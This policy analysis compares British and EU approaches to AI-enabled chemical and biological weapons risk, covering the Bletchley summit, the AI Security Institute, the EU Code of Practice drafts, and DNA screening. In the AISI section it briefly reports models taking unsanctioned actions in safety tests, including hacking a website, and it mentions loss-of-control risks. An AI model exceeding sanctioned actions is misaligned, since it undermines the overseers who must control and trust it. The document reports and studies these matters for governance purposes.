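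Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, had a conflict of interest to manage because he had been an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining. But even if some members shared an outlook, it does not follow that they chose biology, or that the security officials working with them would have chosen differently.

The attendee list partly supports the charge that companies dominated the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organizations, half of them headquartered in the United States. The list also includes 46 academic and civil-society bodies, among them the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on harms AI already causes. But attendance is a poor measure of influence, because the organizers had settled the summit's scope before most guests arrived.

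The focus on rare, future misuse probably suited the largest companies. It let them appear as partners in national security, while arguments about bias, copyright or market power would have been about their ordinary business. Concern about models that nobody can withdraw after release also puts the most pressure on competitors that publish their models openly.

Some of the criticism applies less well to biology. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit was mainly concerned with existential risk, but someone could agree with him that AI is unlikely to end the world and still worry about an attack that kills a few hundred people. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is very inexact. The government was extrapolating about biology, and tests by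 the UK AI Security Institute have since confirmed its prediction that models would learn much more. The practical value of that knowledge to an attacker is still disputed.

The organizers replied that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered, but that other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already addressing them. They wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people. They also gave one of the eight roundtables to societal risks. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired it, and its participants borrowed the other side's language, describing AI as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

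This is a reasonable defence of a two-day agenda. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak could point to some successes. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough, though he had chaired a roundtable there. The defence is weaker for the permanent institution that followed, because its priorities lasted much longer.

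### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute in his October speech, and the Taskforce became its core. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early tests. The first was dual-use capabilities, including help with "biological or chemical science", cybercrime and disinformation. The others were societal impacts, the security of AI systems and loss of control. The institute would not be a regulator.

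The list of misuse risks soon became shorter. In February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the misuse team was concentrating on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber-attacks. Nine leading companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing new models before and after release, and the institute had begun those tests.

Work on present harms was less secure. Just before the summit, the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, but by the following February Chowdhury had left to concentrate on other projects. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of research on societal impacts. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the institute's work did not centre on bias or discrimination. The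 statement put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute did study.

The critics were partly right about the longer term, because biology stayed on the agenda after 2023, while work on bias, which the founding paper had included, moved to other parts of government.

### Biology at the later summits

Biology was still prominent when governments met in Seoul in May 2024. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published just beforehand, included the institute's first public test results, some on chemistry and biology. The ministers' statement from Seoul was more explicit than the Bletchley Declaration. It listed help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons as a possible severe risk, and referred to the treaties that ban these weapons.

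CLTR's part in preparing for the Seoul summit is better documented than its part in Bletchley. It joined a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and commented on the interim version of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Its published list of activities does not identify any change to the text that resulted from its comments.

The Paris summit in February 2025, which the French hosts called the AI Action Summit, had a different emphasis. Its main statement concentrated on access to AI, work and the environment. Britain and the United States did not sign it. India's AI Impact Summit, a year later, also had economic development and wider access among its main themes.

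The scientific report brought biology into these meetings even when the hosts had other priorities. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, the first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out shortly before the Indian summit and also covered biological misuse. Bengio, who had advised the Taskforce and reviewed the British discussion paper, chaired both editions.

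## How chemical and biological risk entered the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act mentioned chemical and biological weapons before anyone began drafting the Code of Practice. The mention is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede a European law's binding articles. The experts who wrote the Code made these weapons one of four risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess. G7 governments and the AI companies' own safety practices seem to have influenced that decision more than European biosecurity groups did, although the drafts rarely name anyone who asked for a change.

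### Where the wording began

In recital 110, EU legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified several risks from general-purpose AI models that needed attention. The list, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for designing, developing, acquiring or using weapons. It also includes cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation, and bias and discrimination.

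The passage closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The G7 list resembles one in the voluntary commitments that leading American AI companies had made to the White House that July. CLTR did not publish its paper on AI and biological weapons until October, so the phrase about barriers to entry did not originate in that paper.

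A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but does not create a duty. The Act's binding definition of systemic risk does not mention weapons. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products companies build on one model. The impact may come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore gives fundamental rights and public health equal standing.

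### Which models the duties cover

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, whose members include CLTR's Cassidy Nelson. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the 10²⁵ threshold still applies.

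A common rule of thumb is to estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. A language model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The same model trained on 20 trillion pieces would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold.

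Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion pieces of DNA sequence takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, and many biological tools are far smaller. The 40-billion-parameter model would pass the lower mark of 10²³ that CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives for general-purpose models. But its developer would have only the lighter duties on transparency and copyright, and only if the model were also general-purpose. The systemic-risk rules can therefore cover a chatbot that operates a biological tool but not the tool itself.

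Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four further duties:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it behave badly
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware against cyber-attack

The Code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets these duties. A company that does not follow it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the European Union's *Article 55* (2024).

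### How the CBRN wording changed

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and they published three drafts before the final text. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out in November 2024, followed by its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed the safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025.

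| Version | CBRN risk | Other risks on the core list |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | Enabling weapons attacks, for example by "significantly lowering" the barriers for malicious actors | Cyber-attacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination |
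| March 2025 | Enabling attacks "or accidents", by significantly lowering the barriers or increasing the potential impact | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| July 2025 | Enabling attacks or accidents, by significantly lowering the barriers or significantly increasing the impact | Cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation |

The December draft set a higher threshold with the word "significantly". A model that only repeats a textbook gives an attacker some help but hardly lowers a barrier. The wording is close to the idea of uplift, though no version gives a figure for what counts as significant. The experts also added a note that the entry was not meant to restrict legitimate research.

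In March the drafters widened their description of the risk in two ways. "Accidents" covers a well-meaning scientist who follows bad advice from a model and releases something by mistake. "Increasing the potential impact" covers people who already have the skills and could do greater harm with AI. The description now pairs lower barriers with greater impact, which resembles Sandbrink's 2023 distinction. It also avoids the fault that Richard Moulange finds in company thresholds, because a "malicious actor" can have any level of training. Neither resemblance proves that the drafters borrowed from Sandbrink or Moulange.

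The July text narrowed the part about impact by adding a second "significantly". The list of activities had covered only the design, development, acquisition and use of weapons. The July text added their release and distribution, and extended the whole list to "related weapons or materials". A company that tests only whether its model can explain laboratory work would now miss part of the risk. The note protecting research was gone by March, but the July text encourages companies to find methods of "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

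### Why discrimination left the core list

Recital 110 mentions both weapons and discrimination, so it cannot explain why CBRN stayed on the core list and discrimination did not. In December the experts had published their criteria for choosing risks. Under these criteria, a risk should appear in major international documents, such as the G7 code and the interim international scientific report on AI safety. Model developers should also be able to assess the risk, and someone should already have shown that at least part of it can be assessed.

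CBRN risk met these criteria well because companies and the British institute were already evaluating models for it. But researchers had also been testing models for bias for years, and discrimination was still on the list in December.

The experts gave a different reason when they removed it in March. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced models, and they thought other parts of the AI Act, or laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with some of the serious risks they had removed. They moved risks to fundamental rights to a second list, "for potential consideration". Companies had to select a risk from that list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it came from the model's advanced capabilities.

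This argument has some merit. Even a weak, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants, whereas fixing a failed virology experiment takes a capable one. The EU also had laws against discrimination, but no other law required AI companies to test whether their products could help someone build a weapon. However, the Act's definition names fundamental rights alongside public health, and critics could reasonably ask why the experts had treated them so differently. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, civil-society organizations complained that the draft covered rights only "on an informational basis". They said the draft also departed from the international scientific report, which the experts had used as a guide.

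The final text restored some of what the March draft had removed. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they list the systemic risks their model might pose. They decide for themselves whether any of those rights risks is systemic, but must treat CBRN risks as systemic. They must also set measurable danger levels for CBRN risks, but can use other criteria for a rights risk if such levels do not suit it.

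### What a signatory does about CBRN risk

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage all its systemic risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. ALLAI (2025), which analysed the Code, explains that the company then works through several steps for each major decision, such as releasing a model. For CBRN they look like this:

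1. Identify the risk. CBRN is on the core list, so the company cannot leave it out.
2. Model scenarios. The company describes how its model might contribute to an attack or accident, for example by helping a biology graduate with work outside their own specialism. It draws on past incidents, published research and interviews with experts.
3. Evaluate the model. Methods include written questions, practical tasks and trials that measure uplift. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
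4. Set acceptance levels. The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It compares the model with "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin.
5. Mitigate. If the risk is too high, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests or limit access to vetted users.
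6. Report. Before release the AI Office receives a Model Report with the test results, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would stop being valid. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and what it produced in each relevant test.

The company goes on monitoring the model after release.

The safety margin could matter when the evidence is this uncertain. Suppose a company set a tier at the point where its model makes success at a harmless laboratory task 1.5 times as likely. The 2026 trial with novices in Boston produced an estimate of 1.4, just below the tier, but the plausible range went up to 2.62. A company that took the margin seriously could not assume its model was below the tier.

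Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. A company can skip independent testing if the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", or if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as that reference, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The older model does not need to have been assessed under the Code. This rule is lenient, but it should matter less each year, because a new model does not qualify if it clearly scores higher than the reference on the relevant tests.

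### Who put it there

Three groups worked on the safety chapter, each led by a chair and two vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on companies' internal governance. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome.

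Several of the nine had links to the British debate. Bengio and Schaake had contributed to the Bletchley summit. Vice-chair Nitarshan Rajkumar was advising the UK government when it set up the AI Safety Institute. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, works at GovAI, which began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Not everyone in the group was alarmed about biology, since vice-chair Anka Reuel had co-written the 2024 review that found no immediate risk from the models of the time. None of the nine came from CLTR, CSER or the disarmament institutes.

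The companies' influence is easiest to see in the structure of the Code, which commits signatories to a more demanding version of the safety frameworks that leading developers had already published. The March draft cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. That draft was close enough to existing practice that *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could compare its measures with companies' voluntary commitments. A risk that companies already tested for was also more likely to pass the December selection tests. CBRN would have been an easy risk for companies to accept, though this does not mean they asked for it to be on the list.

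Government AI safety institutes had some influence on method. The drafters said they would take account of the institutes' standards, as the Act's reference to international approaches allows. The final Code also tells companies to consider relevant information from the institutes' international network, if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

The influence of European biosecurity groups is much harder to trace. The European Commission received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 comments on that draft and 336 on the second. In their notes, the experts describe many changes as responses to "stakeholders", but do not connect any change in the CBRN wording to CLTR, CSER, SIPRI or another named organization, though any of them may have responded to the consultation. CBRN risk was already in the recital before the consultation opened, so a submission could have affected the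 details or emphasis without being the reason CBRN was included.

SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on managing AI risks, played a visible part in the discussion around the Code. SaferAI's Siméon Campos was one of Stelling's co-authors. In a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*, he described CBRN as one of four risks that companies have to manage "by default". The talk explains the Code's requirements but is not evidence that SaferAI shaped them.

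### Too speculative or too weak?

The drafters used the precautionary principle to justify the EU's decision to single out CBRN risk, which nobody has been able to measure well. This principle lets officials act on a serious danger before the science is complete. A company must investigate CBRN risk, but it can conclude that the risk is acceptable and release the model. The company's effort should be in proportion to the danger. AI Office staff have since co-written a paper on this subject in *Science*, announced by the European Commission (2026).

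Measuring the risk is a harder problem. NTI (2026), which is convening a working group of organizations that run these tests, distinguishes evaluations of a model, of its safeguards and of how AI changes what people can do, and warns that none of them "directly measure biological risk". To address this, the Code requires scenarios and an estimate of probability as well as test scores. But there is no agreed way to convert a virology test score into the probability of an attack, and the Code allows an estimate as loose as "moderate".

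Other critics think companies have too much freedom, and the drafts partly support them. In December the experts wanted risk tiers to be on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible. They dropped this in March because it conflicted with the flexibility they had given companies elsewhere. The March draft still required one or more CBRN tiers that the company considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. By July a company needed only one tier that its model had not yet reached. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and reach opposite conclusions about release.

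In the drafters' defence, a fixed limit based on 2025 tests would probably be out of date by now. Companies also have to justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can compare them. That seems a reasonable compromise for the first version of a code, but it would be less reasonable in later versions if officials never used the comparison to set a common minimum.

The exceptions to outside testing are harder to defend. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and between 62 and 87 per cent of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Audits were among the eight measures with the most support.

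In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and cited Britain's AISI as an example of how a government could recruit technical experts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the unit now has just over 40.

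For biology, the threshold can also miss small, specialised models. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that the Act must adequately cover the most critical risks, including malicious use, if other countries are to follow its example. CLTR and RAND's index of biological tools suggests that some of this risk lies outside the Code.

### Who signed and who refused

The Code has 29 signatories, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter report. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the CBRN commitments but not those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. It was objecting to the Code in general, not to CBRN testing.

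An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that had not signed the code by March 2026. This matters for biological risk because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and modify. Even without signing, the companies have legal duties under the Act if their models meet its conditions and are on the EU market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

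The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials talked about supplementing pre-release tests with information on how people use the models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. That could be especially useful for CBRN risks. For example, Anthropic's disclosure of five suspicious users gives some evidence about who asks for dangerous help, which laboratory trials cannot provide.

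### The Commission's own CBRN tests

The Commission does not have to rely entirely on what companies report. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (May 2025) reported that the Commission was looking for outside help to assess systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described six contracts worth €9.08 million in total. Four match the core risks in the Code. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won the fifth, which covers "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents.

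FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI as a subcontractor for threat modelling. Over three years, the group will hold workshops on possible attacks, propose danger thresholds, test models and brief the Commission on new developments. SecureBio will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026).

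This is the clearest role any organization with roots in the Oxford circle has in the EU's CBRN work, and it came after the Code was finished. It also gives people from that circle some influence over what the Commission treats as dangerous, since the workshops will produce thresholds. If the Commission had split the budget equally, each contract would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, which would not pay for many large laboratory trials.

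The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires the contractors to develop new evaluations that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy should stop developers from training their models to pass, and it avoids publishing a list of dangerous questions. However, outside scientists will not be able to check the quality of the questions unless the Commission gives some of them access.

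## Voluntary testing in Britain and legal duties in the EU

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that companies agree to share. The EU can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. British testers probably know more about biology, but EU officials have more power to act on what they find. Neither system does much about small biological design tools that anyone can download. The two systems are becoming more similar, since British ministers are considering new laws and the EU still leaves most of the testing to companies.

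### What AISI can see and publish

AISI has no legal right to examine a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That works for AI in hospitals, which already have regulators, but it works poorly for biological misuse, because no regulator supervises somebody who asks a chatbot for help at home.

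The company therefore decides which version of a model AISI sees, and for how long. No published agreement appears to set out these terms, or what AISI may say afterwards. In August 2026 AISI reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions in safety tests, including hacking a website, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). So AISI can publish unwelcome results about companies it relies on. It also has good reason to keep some biological findings secret, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out, or whether it withheld a result for safety or because a company objected.

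A company that refuses testing faces little more than bad publicity. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by press reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park. AISI can test a model after release, as any customer would, but the public already has access to it by then.

MPs returned to the problem in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model or halt its deployment. The MPs also point out that cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This may be the most serious gap, because a company can be entirely open with AISI, be told that its biological safeguards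 are weak, and still release the model.

### The case for the British approach

The best argument for AISI is that its specialist staff can use secret information about what attackers are trying to do. This matters more in biology than in most areas of AI testing, because much of the relevant evidence is classified and some test questions should never be public.

A company may also be more open with a tester that cannot punish it. Suppose its engineers discover late in development that a model is unexpectedly good at fixing failed virology experiments. They can ask AISI's biologists how worried to be, whereas a regulator could use the question as evidence against the company.

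AISI can change what it studies without waiting for a law. It has examined protein models and agents that rebuild biological tools, neither of which fits easily into legislation written for chatbots. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but describes its path as delicate now that calls for regulation are growing.

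Money is less of a problem than it was. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the November Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It does not say how much of this will go to AISI.

Voluntary testing protects people only as well as the least cooperative company allows. If nine out of ten developers let AISI test their models, but the tenth releases an equally capable one that anyone can download and modify, the testing removes much less than 90 per cent of the risk.

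### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, and the Act gives it four main powers:

1. **Documents.** Under Article 91 it can require a company to hand over its technical documentation and other information.
2. **Testing.** Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can ask for access to the source code.
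3. **Changes.** Under Article 93 it can ask the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101 it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The offences include breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a request for changes.

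A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which gives it a strong reason to respond to EU regulators.

The July 2026 amendments left the threshold for systemic risk unchanged. Under the original timetable, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, which is very little time for a contested investigation, so it is too early to judge them by results.

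### The case for the European approach

The EU duties apply whether or not a company wants to cooperate, whereas AISI could only ask companies to let it test their models. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but it still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of any sufficiently powerful model it sells in the EU.

The rules may also protect people outside the EU. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train different models for different markets, because training one costs so much. If a company removes dangerous biological information from its training data to satisfy the AI Office, British users get the safer model too. Safeguards added after training are less likely to protect people elsewhere, because a company could in principle switch them off for customers outside the EU.

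However, the Act does not require companies to get official approval before releasing a model. The AI Office's small safety unit must handle every kind of systemic risk, and companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET notes that signatories have to publish summaries of their safety reports only in limited circumstances. The public may therefore learn more about a model's biological abilities from Britain's voluntary system than from the EU's compulsory one.

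### A chatbot on sale in both markets

A hypothetical American company has trained a chatbot with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and plans to launch it in Britain and the EU on the same day. The company's own tests show that the chatbot is very good at explaining why virology experiments fail.

In Britain, AISI asks for early access and the company gives it three weeks. AISI's experts find that the safeguards stop crude requests but not a patient specialist. They recommend delaying the launch, but the company disagrees. A minister can call the chief executive, but no official has a clear power to delay the launch on biological grounds.

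In the EU, the company has to assess the risk itself. If it has signed the Code, it must treat chemical and biological weapons as a systemic risk, normally bring in outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report before the launch. It can still launch on its planned date. If officials find the report unconvincing, they can demand more information, test the model, and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. The company may be fined if it refuses. This process could take months. Withdrawing the model would still help if it ran only on the company's own computers, but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

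The best result would come from combining AISI's knowledge of the weakness with the AI Office's power to act on it. But AISI does not have to share what it found, and its arrangement with the company might prevent it from doing so.

If the company refused to deal with either body, AISI would have to wait for the public release to test the chatbot. The AI Office could insist on access, unless the company kept the chatbot out of the EU. In that case people in the EU would go without a useful product, and Britain would have a chatbot that no government had tested.

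### A small protein-design tool

In a hypothetical case, a university group in Leeds trains a protein-design tool to develop better enzymes for medicine. The training uses 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. A colleague in Copenhagen puts the tool on a public website, where anyone can download it. Some months later, a toxicologist notices that it could also help design something harmful.

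No British law required anyone to test the tool for misuse. AISI could have studied it, and a funder or journal could have asked about misuse, but none of them had to.

The EU's AI Act probably does not cover specialised biological tools either, for reasons Halstead gave when the Act was new. A tool that does only one kind of biological work is unlikely to count as general-purpose. The Act's separate "high-risk" category depends on a system's intended purpose, and the developers of a medical tool do not intend it to make weapons. The Commission cannot add biological weapons to that category without new legislation. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

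| | Chatbot, Britain | Chatbot, EU | Protein tool, Britain | Protein tool, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it before release? | The company, and AISI if invited | The company, normally with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | Nobody has to | Nobody has to |
| Which officials can demand access? | None | The AI Office | None | Probably none |
| Who can stop a release? | The company | The company or the Commission | The developers | The developers |
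| Can anyone withdraw it later? | The company | The company, or the Commission by request backed by fines | No, because people have copies | No, because people have copies |

Lowering the threshold would not fix this. At 10²¹ operations, the rules would cover many harmless models. Halstead also doubts that computing power is a good measure of how dangerous a biological tool is.

Compulsory testing would be hard to design too. People who test a chatbot mostly check whether it will reveal things experts already know. Testing a design tool in the same way might produce new and dangerous information, and finding out whether the design works might then require a risky experiment. Halstead therefore prefers regular literature reviews, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also recommended in 2024. Officials can use these reviews to identify which tools to worry about, but usually only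 after the tools have been released.

The rules for chatbots would help only if a chatbot operated the protein tool for its users. Otherwise, the best time for legal intervention would be later, when someone ordered the DNA needed to make the design.

### British screening: from guidance towards a law

In October 2024, Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. In explaining the guidance, the UK government wrote that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk".

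In February 2026, Vallance told Parliament that the science ministry was still monitoring how many suppliers and users had adopted the guidance. In July the UK government gave itself another year to decide whether to make it statutory.

In August, ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories that make DNA to verify that their customers were legitimate and to tell the authorities about warning signs, such as a request for a worrying sequence. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genetic datasets.

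The duty to report suspicious orders to the authorities could be as important as the screening, because a report lets the police investigate, while just turning the customer away protects only the supplier.

Unnamed sources described these plans. On the record, a government spokesperson said only that ministers were "actively weighing" what more might be needed. No screening bill appears to have been introduced by early December.

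### The EU's proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, mainly to help the industry grow. Its biosecurity rules would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen each order and check whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. The rules would also cover machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law.

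| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Rule now | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | No EU-wide duty to screen |
| Plan | A possible change to existing law | A duty in the proposed Biotech Act |
| Main advantage | One parliament could pass it fairly quickly | One rule for 27 countries |
| Main weakness | Covers a small part of the world market | Needs agreement among many governments |

Both the UK and the EU are moving towards mandatory screening, and the EU has gone further by publishing a proposal. A common European rule would deal with the problem Rose described to the Lords, that a supplier can undercut its competitors by not screening. A British law would deal with it only among British suppliers.

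The Star's report acknowledges that British rules can achieve little unless other centres of DNA synthesis adopt similar ones. Screening might spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to its market, suppliers elsewhere would adopt it for commercial reasons. An EU rule could have a similar effect on British companies with European customers.

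Screening would give the authorities a chance to catch a harmful design from the Leeds tool, which the AI rules would miss. But a law that specified today's screening method in detail would become outdated as design tools improved.

### The promise to legislate "wherever necessary"

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan also told AI companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. The Cabinet Office's announcement mostly concerned cyber-attacks and AI agents that escape human control, and it contained no measure on biological weapons.

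A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd, describes much broader powers that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make them run tests, and penalise those that refused.

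Both accounts could be right, since a clause with a modest purpose can give ministers wide powers. Smith explains that an AI developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model.

Even Smith's version would be an awkward tool for biosecurity. The Bill exists to protect essential services, such as the electricity supply, from cyber-attack, and a chatbot that helps somebody with laboratory work does not obviously threaten them. The power might give British testers access to a company that had refused them, but a court could reasonably question whether it covered tests for biological risks.

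In later statements, the government moved away from a general AI law. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass the Cyber Bill, but named no other AI bill. It also said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. International agreement would come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

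On 6 December, eight weeks after Narayan's promise, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a government can think a law on DNA orders necessary and a law on testing AI models unwise. But compulsory testing now seems unlikely soon, even if some took "wherever necessary" to mean it was coming.

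### Would a British law cost Britain access?

Reynolds objects that the leading models come from the United States and China. If Britain alone made testing compulsory, companies might not offer it their newest models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the Prime Minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

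The risk is real but appears modest from the available figures. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith uses the figures to argue against regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so something else must have caused the delays there. The gap between Britain and the EU is four releases in every 100. Even if the AI Act explained all of it, which is unlikely given Europe's other rules on data and competition, the effect would be fairly small.

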